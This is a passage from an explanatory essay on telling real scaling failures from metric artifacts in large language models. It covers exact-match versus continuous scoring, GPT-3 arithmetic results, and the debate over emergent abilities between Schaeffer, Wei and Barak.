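# Telling Real Scaling Failures from Metric Artifacts in Large Language Models

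## Scaling curves, scoring rules and why a curve can look flat

A scaling failure is a task on which larger language models do no better than smaller ones at telling right answers from wrong ones. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers reported dozens of tasks that seemed to fit this description. Some of those reports were right. In others, the flat line was a metric artifact, meaning the models' probabilities were improving but the scoring rule did not reflect the improvement. On still other tasks, performance improved once researchers trained a bigger model or let the model write out its working before answering. Telling these cases apart depends on what is plotted on each axis of the graph.

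### Models, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split a corpus of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a token is usually a bit shorter than a word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters.

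Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and that working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. GPT-3, the 2020 model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs.

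A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. OpenAI's researchers, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), trained GPT-3 in eight sizes on the same 300 billion tokens. To draw a scaling curve, a researcher gives every model in a family the same test and plots one point per model, with size or training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the score on the vertical one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, list the families behind most of the curves from this period:

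| Family | Developer | Sizes listed | Parameters, smallest to largest | Training compute of the largest (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 5.54 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 5.63 × 10²³ |
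| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8 billion to 540 billion | 2.53 × 10²⁴ |

The compute figures are rough. *LaMDA* (2022) gives Google's own estimate for its largest model as $3.55 \times 10^{23}$, calculated from chip count, chip speed and 57.7 days of running time. That is about a third less than the figure in the table. The difference hardly matters on a logarithmic axis, and the spacing of the points matters more. Wei and colleagues list no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold gap, and only three PaLM models. Training recipes can also differ within a model family. The largest LaMDA model was trained on five times as many tokens as the 29-billion-parameter model, so it used 24 times as much compute with less than five times as many parameters.

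A larger model does not always take more compute to train. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used roughly the compute budget of Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A plot of performance against parameters shows the smaller model scoring higher, while a plot against compute puts the two at nearly the same horizontal position, with Chinchilla above Gopher.

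### Smooth loss, uneven tasks

The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. On general text it falls very regularly. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it with a power law, $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$, in which $N_c$ is a constant, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Some of their trends span more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI's researchers carried the trend against compute two orders of magnitude further with GPT-3 and saw only slight departures from it. Hoffmann and colleagues use a form with a floor,

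$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ stands for the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of scale removes. Why the loss should follow a power law at all remains unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out that any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model might produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly. They compare a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict than a seasonal average. In one of their examples, Google models were tested on writing short programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders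 of magnitude in model size. On most of the tasks that OpenAI tried with GPT-3, however, scores rose fairly smoothly with size.

### Scoring rules

Language model tests have two main formats, multiple-choice and free-form. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator computes the probability the model gives each option, often averaged per token so that long options are not at a disadvantage, and takes the most probable option as the answer. In a free-form test, the model writes an answer and the evaluator compares it with a target. The prompt usually begins with a few solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting.

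Six terms cover most of what happens next.

- Chance level is the score that random guessing would get. On a test with four options it is 25%; for a four-digit number written from scratch it is practically zero.
- Exact match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target string and 0 otherwise. If the target is 4821, the output 4831 scores 0, and so does "banana".
- Multiple-choice accuracy gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a probability of 0.49 on the correct one scores 0 and a probability of 0.51 scores 1.
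- Cross-entropy loss on a task is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 4.6 to 2.3, even if some wrong answer is still the favourite.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With two options, a probability of 0.3 on the correct one gives $(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$, and a probability of 0.49 gives 0.26.
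- Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens that turn the output into the target. If every digit is a token, 4831 is one step from 4821 and 7777 is four steps away.

Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are discrete, so small changes in the model's probabilities usually don't change them. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are continuous. Edit distance is harder to classify because it is a whole number for any single output, but its average over many outputs is almost proportional to the rate of wrong tokens. For this reason, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses it as the continuous alternative to exact match.

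A falling continuous score, such as the Brier score or cross-entropy loss, doesn't always mean a better model. On a two-option test, one model might give the correct option a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, while a second gives it 0.5 every time. Neither is more accurate than guessing, but the second has a Brier score of 0.25 rather than 0.49 and a loss of 0.7 rather than 2.3, because it is less confident. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect on three multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes. The loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, and the two separated only past a certain scale. So a curve counts as a scaling failure if, over the range of models tested, neither accuracy nor a continuous score shows any gain in separating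 right answers from wrong ones. An improvement in a continuous score is a reason to check whether the gap between right and wrong options has grown.

### BIG-bench and emergent abilities

BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, ranging from arithmetic to question answering in Persian. LaMDA's outputs on these tasks are public, so outsiders can rescore them.

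Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a scaling curve, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs well above it. They sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and listed 58 as rising smoothly and 67 as emergent, of which 42 took off only with a PaLM model. Another 45 were flat, meaning that no model they examined beat chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these categories. On 27 of them the models beat chance but scale made no difference, on five the larger models did worse, and most of the others had too few examples or incomplete results. The paper acknowledges that the sorting involved judgement about what counts as "near" chance, and two co-authors had to agree on every task they called emergent.

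This definition considers only behaviour, and not everyone accepts it. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that most of the reported jumps are products of the metric, an argument that began with arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favour a stricter proposal from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires both a jump on a benchmark and a compact internal mechanism that explains the new behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested against that standard. The behavioural definition is still the relevant one for reading the curves of 2020 to 2023, because it is the one the people who drew them were using.

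### Five explanations of a flat curve

A flat stretch in a scaling curve has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can hold for the same task. They differ in what a researcher has to change to make the curve move.

1. The scoring rule hides gains. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, the simplest version has a hidden score that grows steadily with scale $s$, $z_s = a \log s + b$, and a benchmark that reports 1 if $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it does not. The reported curve is flat, then jumps, while $z_s$ does nothing unusual at the threshold. Exact match has a similar effect on long answers. If a model gets each of five tokens right half the time, independently, it gets all five right about 3% of the time; at 70% per token the figure is still only 17%. The check is cheap, because it needs no new models: rescore the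 same outputs or probabilities with a continuous metric.

2. The test set, or the set of models, is too small. Resolution is the smallest difference in score that a test can show, and for a test of $n$ questions it is $1/n$. Schaeffer and colleagues explain it with a coin: after two flips the estimated chance of heads can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. One of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues call emergent, on logical arguments, has 32 examples, so its scores move in steps of about three percentage points, and on a two-option test of that length random guessing alone would scatter scores by nearly nine points either way. Small tests also turn low scores into zeros. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will most likely score nothing on a hundred questions. On the other axis, a jump across Gopher's 39-fold gap could be a steep step or a gentle slope, and the plot cannot settle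 which. More questions fix the first problem, and models of intermediate size fix the second.

3. The models are below a threshold. Here the small models really cannot do the task and a larger one trained the same way can. Wei and colleagues offer an intuition for why that might happen: a task that takes $l$ reasoning steps in sequence may need a network with a depth on the order of $l$ layers. Better evidence comes from Du and colleagues, whose result appears in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). They found that abilities appear when the loss on general text reaches a certain tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not make the tipping point go away. The trouble with this explanation is that nobody can confirm it without training the larger model. Until then, below-threshold performance and permanent failure produce the same flat line.

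4. The prompt withholds needed working. A prompt that demands the answer straight away forces the model to do every step before it writes its first token. Chain-of-thought prompting lets it write the intermediate steps first. Testing the explanation takes only a new prompt, but a negative result is weak evidence in small models. On mathematical word problems, Wei and colleagues report, chain-of-thought prompting overtook ordinary prompting only at around $10^{23}$ FLOPs, so a family that stops short of that would look flat or worse with either prompt.

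5. The training method does not teach the task. Some tasks may lie so far from anything in the training text that more of the same training never reaches them. Wei and colleagues raise this possibility, and their sorting fits it in places: 8 of the 13 BIG-bench tasks tagged as visual reasoning were flat, which is unsurprising for models that learn from text. A change of recipe can then do what a change of size did not. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size and trained with more compute, stayed near it. Wei and colleagues suspect PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and details such as how it splits up numbers. They could not isolate the cause, since retraining a model of that size for every difference would cost too much.

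### Why the verdict matters for forecasting

Ganguli and colleagues say scaling laws make large training runs less risky because a developer can calculate in advance what a given reduction in loss will cost. But the laws don't predict performance on a single task. Someone with only the GPT-3 models under 6 billion parameters would have seen accuracy below 1% on three-digit addition at every size, and could reasonably have concluded that larger models would fail too. The 13-billion-parameter model reached 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

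The right forecast from a flat curve depends on why the curve is flat. If the scoring rule flattened it, a continuous score from the small models already shows a trend to extrapolate. If there were too few questions or too few models, the forecast should be wide until someone collects more data. If the models were tested without chain of thought, an existing model may already have the ability, and the forecast for larger models starts from too low a base. If the training method is at fault, more compute won't help, and any breakthrough may come from a smaller model trained on different data. The hardest case is an ability that appears only above a certain scale, because the small models contain little or no information about when it will appear. This case also worries Ganguli and colleagues most on safety grounds, since a harmful ability could appear in a large model after tests had found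 no sign of it in smaller ones.

Wei and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss, a continuous score, improved on all six of the emergent BIG-bench tasks they checked, at scales where the ordinary score was still near chance. However, they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the ordinary score would start to climb.

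## Multi-digit arithmetic under exact-match scoring

Arithmetic produced some of the best-known flat curves of the period. OpenAI tested all eight sizes of GPT-3 on ten kinds of problem: adding and subtracting two- to five-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, and evaluating short expressions with brackets. Each test had 2,000 random problems phrased as questions ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and OpenAI scored the answers by exact match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests, with 50 solved examples in the prompt.

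| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

On three-digit addition, accuracy stayed below 1% across a more than 50-fold range of model sizes. Accuracy on longer sums began to rise only at even larger sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10% on everything except two-digit addition and subtraction, while the largest model scored 25–26% on four-digit problems and 9–10% on five-digit ones. Wei and colleagues therefore list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at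 175 billion.

The scale at which accuracy began to rise also depended on the model family. On BIG-bench's own arithmetic test, which combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's accuracy rose from near zero at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, while LaMDA's stayed near zero until $10^{23}$ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

Memorisation doesn't explain the largest model's scores. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems in its test and found 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

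### From one token to a whole answer

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jump with a short calculation. Suppose that, within a family, the cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant. They use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

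$$p(N) = e^{-\mathrm{CE}(N)} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

As $N$ grows, $p$ climbs smoothly towards 1. Under exact match, if the model's successes on the $L$ tokens of an answer are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$\text{exact match} \approx p(N)^{L}.$$

For token edit distance they add up instead. Each token is wrong with probability $1-p$, so, leaving aside missing and extra tokens, the expected distance is

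$$\text{edit distance} \approx L\,(1 - p(N)).$$

An appendix to the paper writes this as $L(1-\epsilon)$, but it defines $\epsilon$ as the error rate, so the expression should be $L\epsilon$.

For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these values:

| Per-token success $p$ | Per-token loss | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
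| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token per answer and adds 14 percentage points of exact match. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one wrong token but adds 42 points. The exact-match curve is much steeper in the second step, even though per-token accuracy improved by the same amount in both.

On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the accuracy curve to the right without changing its shape, because $p^L = \exp(-L(N/c)^{\alpha})$ and the factor $L$ can be absorbed into a larger value of $c$. The size of the shift depends on $\alpha$. If every tenfold increase in model size halved the per-token loss, a five-token answer would need a model about 200 times the size to reach the same accuracy as a one-token answer. A family of models that covers three orders of magnitude in size can therefore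 show most of the rise in accuracy for short sums and little but the flat part before it for long ones.

### Test size and false zeros

A small test flattens the curve further. A model with per-token accuracy $p = 0.3$ has an exact-match accuracy of $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, on five-token answers. On a test of 100 such problems, it will score zero about 78% of the time, because $(1-0.3^5)^{100} \approx 0.78$.

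A score of zero gives only an upper bound on accuracy. If the true accuracy is $a$, the chance of failing $n$ problems in a row is $(1-a)^n$, which is close to $e^{-an}$ and drops to 5% when $an$ reaches 3. So zero correct out of $n$ means that accuracy is probably below $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 problems and 0.15% for 2,000. By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 1,200 problems to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer from the model with $p = 0.3$, and about 300,000 at $p = 0.1$.

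This affects edit distance less, because every token counts as a separate observation. Schaeffer and colleagues give the resolution of the per-token error rate as $1/(nL)$, so 100 answers of five tokens each can show differences as small as 0.2 percentage points.

OpenAI's tests had 2,000 problems each, enough to detect low accuracy in the small models. Answering 999, the most common total, to every three-digit addition problem would be right 0.1% of the time, or about twice in 2,000 problems. The smallest GPT-3 model got three right, which is indistinguishable from that baseline. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 right, which is clearly better, but the two results look the same on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

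### The test on four GPT-3 models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family and its InstructGPT variants, which had extra training in following instructions. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI was selling access to them by March 2023. The researchers asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They collected answers at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable next token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

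"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested three predictions, including that the jump in performance would disappear if the models' answers stayed fixed and only the score changed. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores were near zero for the small models and rose sharply for the largest. Edit distance on the same answers improved steadily with model size.

They also predicted that the small models' scores of zero would turn out to be small positive numbers. When they generated more test problems, every model scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. The scores rose smoothly on a logarithmic accuracy axis.

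The results matched the last prediction, that each extra digit in the answer would reduce exact-match accuracy by a roughly constant factor, as $p^L$ does, and increase edit distance by a roughly constant amount, as $L(1-p)$ does.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows that a metric can also create a jump in image models, where nobody had reported one. As small autoencoders (networks that compress a picture and rebuild it) increased in size, their reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the number of images they rebuilt to within a fixed error cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters and digits also improved gradually on single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several images in a row correctly to score a point.

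The arithmetic experiment is strong evidence that the small models had some arithmetic ability, but weaker evidence that their progress was predictable. It covers only four models, and many smooth curves fit four points. The fourth model is 26 times the size of the third, and the gap between them includes the 13-billion-parameter model, at which accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply in OpenAI's tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the shapes of the curves without fitting the three small models and forecasting the large model's score, which is the test a forecaster would care about.

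In a rough check, the simplest version of the calculation, with a single power law, doesn't fit OpenAI's results at eight model sizes. If exact match equals $p^L$, the negative logarithm of the accuracy equals $L$ times the loss per token, so under a single power law it should fall by the same fraction each time the model doubles in size. On three-digit addition, it falls by about 5% per doubling between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, from 6.5 to 4.7. It then roughly halves with each doubling, reaching 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.2 at 175 billion.

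There are two reasons not to read too much into the bend. Lucky guesses keep the small models' accuracy from falling below a certain level, which flattens the left side of the curve. A model that writes its most probable answer also creates a threshold, much as on a multiple-choice test. When the correct digit goes from second most probable to most probable, it starts to count as correct, though its probability has hardly changed. Still, the bend shows that exact match on these sums was harder to extrapolate than the formula suggests, even with enough test problems to detect the small models' successes.

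### Carries and partial credit

The step from $p$ to $p^L$ assumes that errors on different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is false, but defend the assumption because the results qualitatively match the published curves. Addition has one source of dependence in carrying, since the digit in one column depends on whether the column to its right produced a carry.

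Suppose a program adds every column correctly but never carries. On random four-digit numbers, a column on its own produces no carry 55% of the time. The program gets the whole sum right only if none of the last three columns carries, which happens $0.55^3$, or about 17%, of the time. It gets about 64% of the columns right, and $0.64^4$ is also about 17%. The independence formula $p^L$ therefore fits almost perfectly, although the program's errors all come from one missing rule and are not random. A good fit to $p^L$ is thus weak evidence about how a model gets its answers. If the program learned to carry, a continuous score such as per-column accuracy would also jump, from 64% to 100%, along with exact match. The metric-artifact argument depends on $p$ rising smoothly, which has to be checked for each task.

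Dependence can also push exact match far above the formula. A model that gets half the problems entirely right and guesses every digit at random on the rest has 55% of its digits correct. For five-digit answers, the formula predicts 5% exact match, but the model scores 50%. Applying the formula is also harder because $L$ counts tokens, and many of GPT-3's tokens contain two or three digits. A five-digit answer may therefore take only two or three tokens.

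The more common objection is to the edit distance. Berti and colleagues point out that for the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answers 2724 and 9725 are both one token away from the target, though the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. They doubt that such a score measures skill at arithmetic, and they reject the claim that the emergent abilities had disappeared.

Partial credit can also reward estimation, which is easier than addition. For example, a model might always write five digits when the total has five, get the first two right by estimating the total, and guess the other three. It would average 2.7 wrong digits, compared with 4.5 for a model that guesses all five. Its edit distance would be much lower, but it would still get only one sum in a thousand right. If small models improved in this way, the smooth curve would reflect estimation and would be little help in predicting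 when they would learn to add. Scoring each digit position separately would help distinguish the two skills, because estimation gets the leading digits right but leaves the middle and final ones to chance.

Other scoring methods have their own biases. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) reports arithmetic results for Pythia models under exact match, relative error (the error as a proportion of the correct answer) and an edit similarity that runs from 0 to 1. Exact match gave too little information over a range of settings. Relative error was more informative, but it gives more weight to the leading digits. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance was about the same for easy, medium and hard questions and correlated poorly with exact match, which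 makes it hard to predict how many answers will be right from a forecast of edit distance.

The original interpretation of the flat line is still wrong, because the small models beat chance even under exact match when they are tested on enough problems. This result holds whether or not one accepts partial credit.

### Replies from Wei and Barak

Wei and his co-authors anticipated part of the argument in 2022. They wrote that exact match on long answers might make compounding small improvements look like emergence, and that arithmetic could be an example. They thought this explanation was incomplete at best, since they had also found emergent abilities on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues base their response to that point on their meta-analysis of BIG-bench, which has little bearing on arithmetic.

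After the mirage preprint appeared in 2023, Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want. For 15 + 23, the answer 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he thought that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether the model can add. He also answered the complaint that the jump comes from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. When he replotted GPT-3's BIG-bench arithmetic curve on a linear axis, the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained.

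Wei conceded that a smooth score would matter a great deal if it could predict exact-match scores in larger models, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also pointed out that cross-entropy loss isn't always smooth. It has a large kink on a BIG-bench task that asks for transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and on a modified arithmetic task it is only slightly smoother than the ordinary score.

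In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, December 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply around one metre. Barak accepted that many abrupt curves disappear when the metric changes, but argued that not all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, need every step to be right, so success on the whole task matters most, and its curve is steep for the same reason that $p^L$ is.

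Barak also pointed out that forecasters can use the smooth curves only if they can split a task into steps and measure each one, and for many tasks nobody knows how to do this until some model has solved the task. He concluded that someone who could predict exactly the loss of a model trained with $N$ FLOPs might still not know which tasks it can solve that a model trained with $N/10$ cannot.

Arithmetic is the easy case for prediction by this standard, because the steps and the answer length are known and a researcher can generate as many problems as the test needs. If a smooth score can't forecast exact match here, it is unlikely to do so for a task like writing a correct program. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University similarly told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, so in that sense the abilities are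 still unpredictable.

No direct reply from Schaeffer and colleagues to either post is easy to identify, but their wording did soften. In the caption to the main diagram of their May 2023 preprint, they concluded that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". In the version published at NeurIPS at the end of the year, they concluded only that the choice of metrics can explain the observation without a fundamental change in the models. The published paper also lists limitations that bear on Wei's example of 38. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge there that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that people may judge answers by a threshold, though they knew of no study measuring this. They add that nothing in the paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

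Both sides accept that the exact-match curve is steep and that a continuous score improves before it does, but they disagree about whether the steepness matters. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that small GPT-3 models were making progress on long sums, and the flat line was largely a metric artifact made worse by low resolution. Wei's objection still holds for someone who needs to know which model will first add four-digit numbers reliably, because nobody in this exchange used the small models to predict that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested, and repeats the claim that the underlying scores follow a smooth and predictable power law. The bend near 6.7 billion parameters on GPT-3's three-digit sums makes that claim hard to accept as a general statement.

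### Examples, working and longer sums

GPT-3's scores also depended on the prompt. The largest model got 4% of four-digit additions right with no solved examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with 50. A curve for four-digit addition therefore depends on how many solved examples the prompt includes. Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts included only a few, which is one reason not to compare their accuracies directly with OpenAI's.

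Letting a model write out its working changes much more. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment by Nye and colleagues, who trained LaMDA models further to write the intermediate steps of an eight-digit addition in a "scratchpad" before the answer. The scratchpad helped every model of about 40 million parameters or more, a size over 4,000 times smaller than the GPT-3 model that got a tenth of its five-digit sums right when it had to answer at once. The comparison isn't clean, because the LaMDA models had extra training on the task and GPT-3 had none, but it does show that long addition doesn't need a very large network.

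The formula helps show why writing out intermediate steps improves accuracy. If a model must produce a nine-digit total directly and gets each digit right 70% of the time, its exact match is about 4%. If it instead writes 40 tokens of working and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake 67% of the time. The second approach does better, even though the text is more than four times as long, because each token is much easier.

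Per-token errors also compound in today's models when they have no calculator and can't run code. A model that writes one digit per token needs about 99.5% accuracy per token to get 90% of 20-digit answers exactly right, and 99.9% to do the same for 100-digit answers. A small, constant error rate makes exact-match accuracy fall as the numbers get longer, so such a fall doesn't by itself show that a model hasn't learned to add.

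## BIG-bench multiple-choice tasks under discrete and continuous scores

Compounding errors can explain a sudden jump on long sums, but many BIG-bench tasks only require choosing between a few options, so errors can't compound. Scores on some of these tasks still stay flat and then rise suddenly as models grow. To answer Wei's objection about such tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues examined all of BIG-bench to see whether the jumps depend on the task or the metric.

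### The 2023 meta-analysis

If models gain an ability at a certain scale, the gain should appear under any reasonable metric, whereas jumps created by the metric should cluster under a few metrics, whatever the task. Schaeffer and colleagues took the BIG-bench tasks in Wei's hand-compiled catalogue of emergent abilities and counted the jumps under each of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Jumps appeared under only four metrics, and multiple-choice accuracy and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them.

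The 92% figure means little without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, which Schaeffer and colleagues don't report. If the two metrics covered 90% of all tasks, 92% of the emergent ones would be no surprise. Several of the other 37 metrics have names like "gender minority stereotype score" and "targets reached", which suggests that each applies to very few tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways and that the catalogue shows no jumps under the other scores. But if the people who compiled the labels looked only at each task's preferred metric, they may have missed jumps under the others.

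Wei and colleagues grouped the emergent tasks by the keywords their creators had attached and found no clear pattern. Analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation and emotional understanding were among the keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. The lack of a clear pattern gives the metric explanation some indirect support, since task content would be only weakly linked to jumps if the scoring rule mattered more. But most keywords covered fewer than 20 tasks, so a real pattern could have gone unnoticed.

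Schaeffer and colleagues also measured jumps with a formula from the BIG-bench project, the emergence score. If $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th smallest model in a family, the score is

$$\operatorname{sign}\left(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\right)\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}.$$

The numerator is the range of the curve, and the denominator is a typical step between neighbouring models. The sign is positive if the best model is larger than the worst one. Eight models that improve in equal steps get a score of 7. On the GPT-3 results for three-digit addition, the range is 80.25 percentage points and the median step is 0.25 points, so the score is 321. Two-digit addition, which improved earlier and less abruptly, gets 33.

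At most five of the 39 metrics had high emergence scores, including multiple-choice accuracy, exact match and a text-overlap score called ROUGE-L-Sum. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the emergence score as only suggestive, which is wise because a small test can inflate it. If OpenAI had used 100 addition problems instead of 2,000, most of the small GPT-3 models would probably have scored zero. The median step between models could then have been zero too, making the emergence score infinite. Exact match produces many such zeros, so some of its high emergence scores may come from short tests.

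### How many jumps luck could produce

With enough combinations of task, metric and model family, some will show a jump by chance. In both the preprint and the NeurIPS version, Schaeffer and colleagues make this point using 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which they say gives about $10^6$ combinations. But $220 \times 40 \times 10$ is 88,000, or about $10^5$. Even that is too high, because 40 is roughly the number of preferred metrics in the whole benchmark, and they don't all apply to every task. A gender bias metric, for example, doesn't apply to a Persian quiz. With three metrics per task, there would be 6,600 combinations.

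The argument still holds after the correction. If one combination in a thousand jumped by luck, 6,600 of them would still give about seven false jumps. Luck is a weaker explanation for the whole catalogue. If it lifted the largest model of a family clearly above chance on one task in 40, then across three families (GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM), about 15 of the 210 tasks that Wei and colleagues sorted would look emergent by accident. They listed 67 as emergent. Luck could account for some of these, mainly tasks with few questions, but probably not for most of them.

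### Partial credit on written answers

Wei and colleagues had already tried changing the metric in 2022. For three emergent tasks on which the model writes its answer, they plotted every score that BIG-bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text, and BLEURT, which uses a trained neural network to judge similarity. All of these scores give credit for partly correct answers, but performance on all three tasks still jumped under every one. They left out two other tasks, unscrambling words and copying them according to instructions, because credit for overlapping words makes no sense there.

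Schaeffer and colleagues didn't rescore those three tasks, but two of their appendices are relevant to the result. A metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. ROUGE-L-Sum finds the longest sequence of words that the output shares with each reference answer, in order but with gaps allowed, and then combines the matches. If a five-word output matches one reference on words 1 and 2 and another on words 1, 3 and 5, the combined match covers four of the five words, although neither reference matches more than three. This helps accurate models most, because a word that misses one reference can still match another. In simulations, the score fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

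BLEU multiplies its components. It measures the share of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also appear in a reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. An output of "hello there general" scores zero against an identical reference, because a three-word text contains no run of four. On longer texts, if each token is right with probability $p$ independently and there are no lucky matches, the four shares are about $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and $p^4$, so

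$$\text{BLEU} \approx \left(p \cdot p^2 \cdot p^3 \cdot p^4\right)^{1/4} = p^{2.5}.$$

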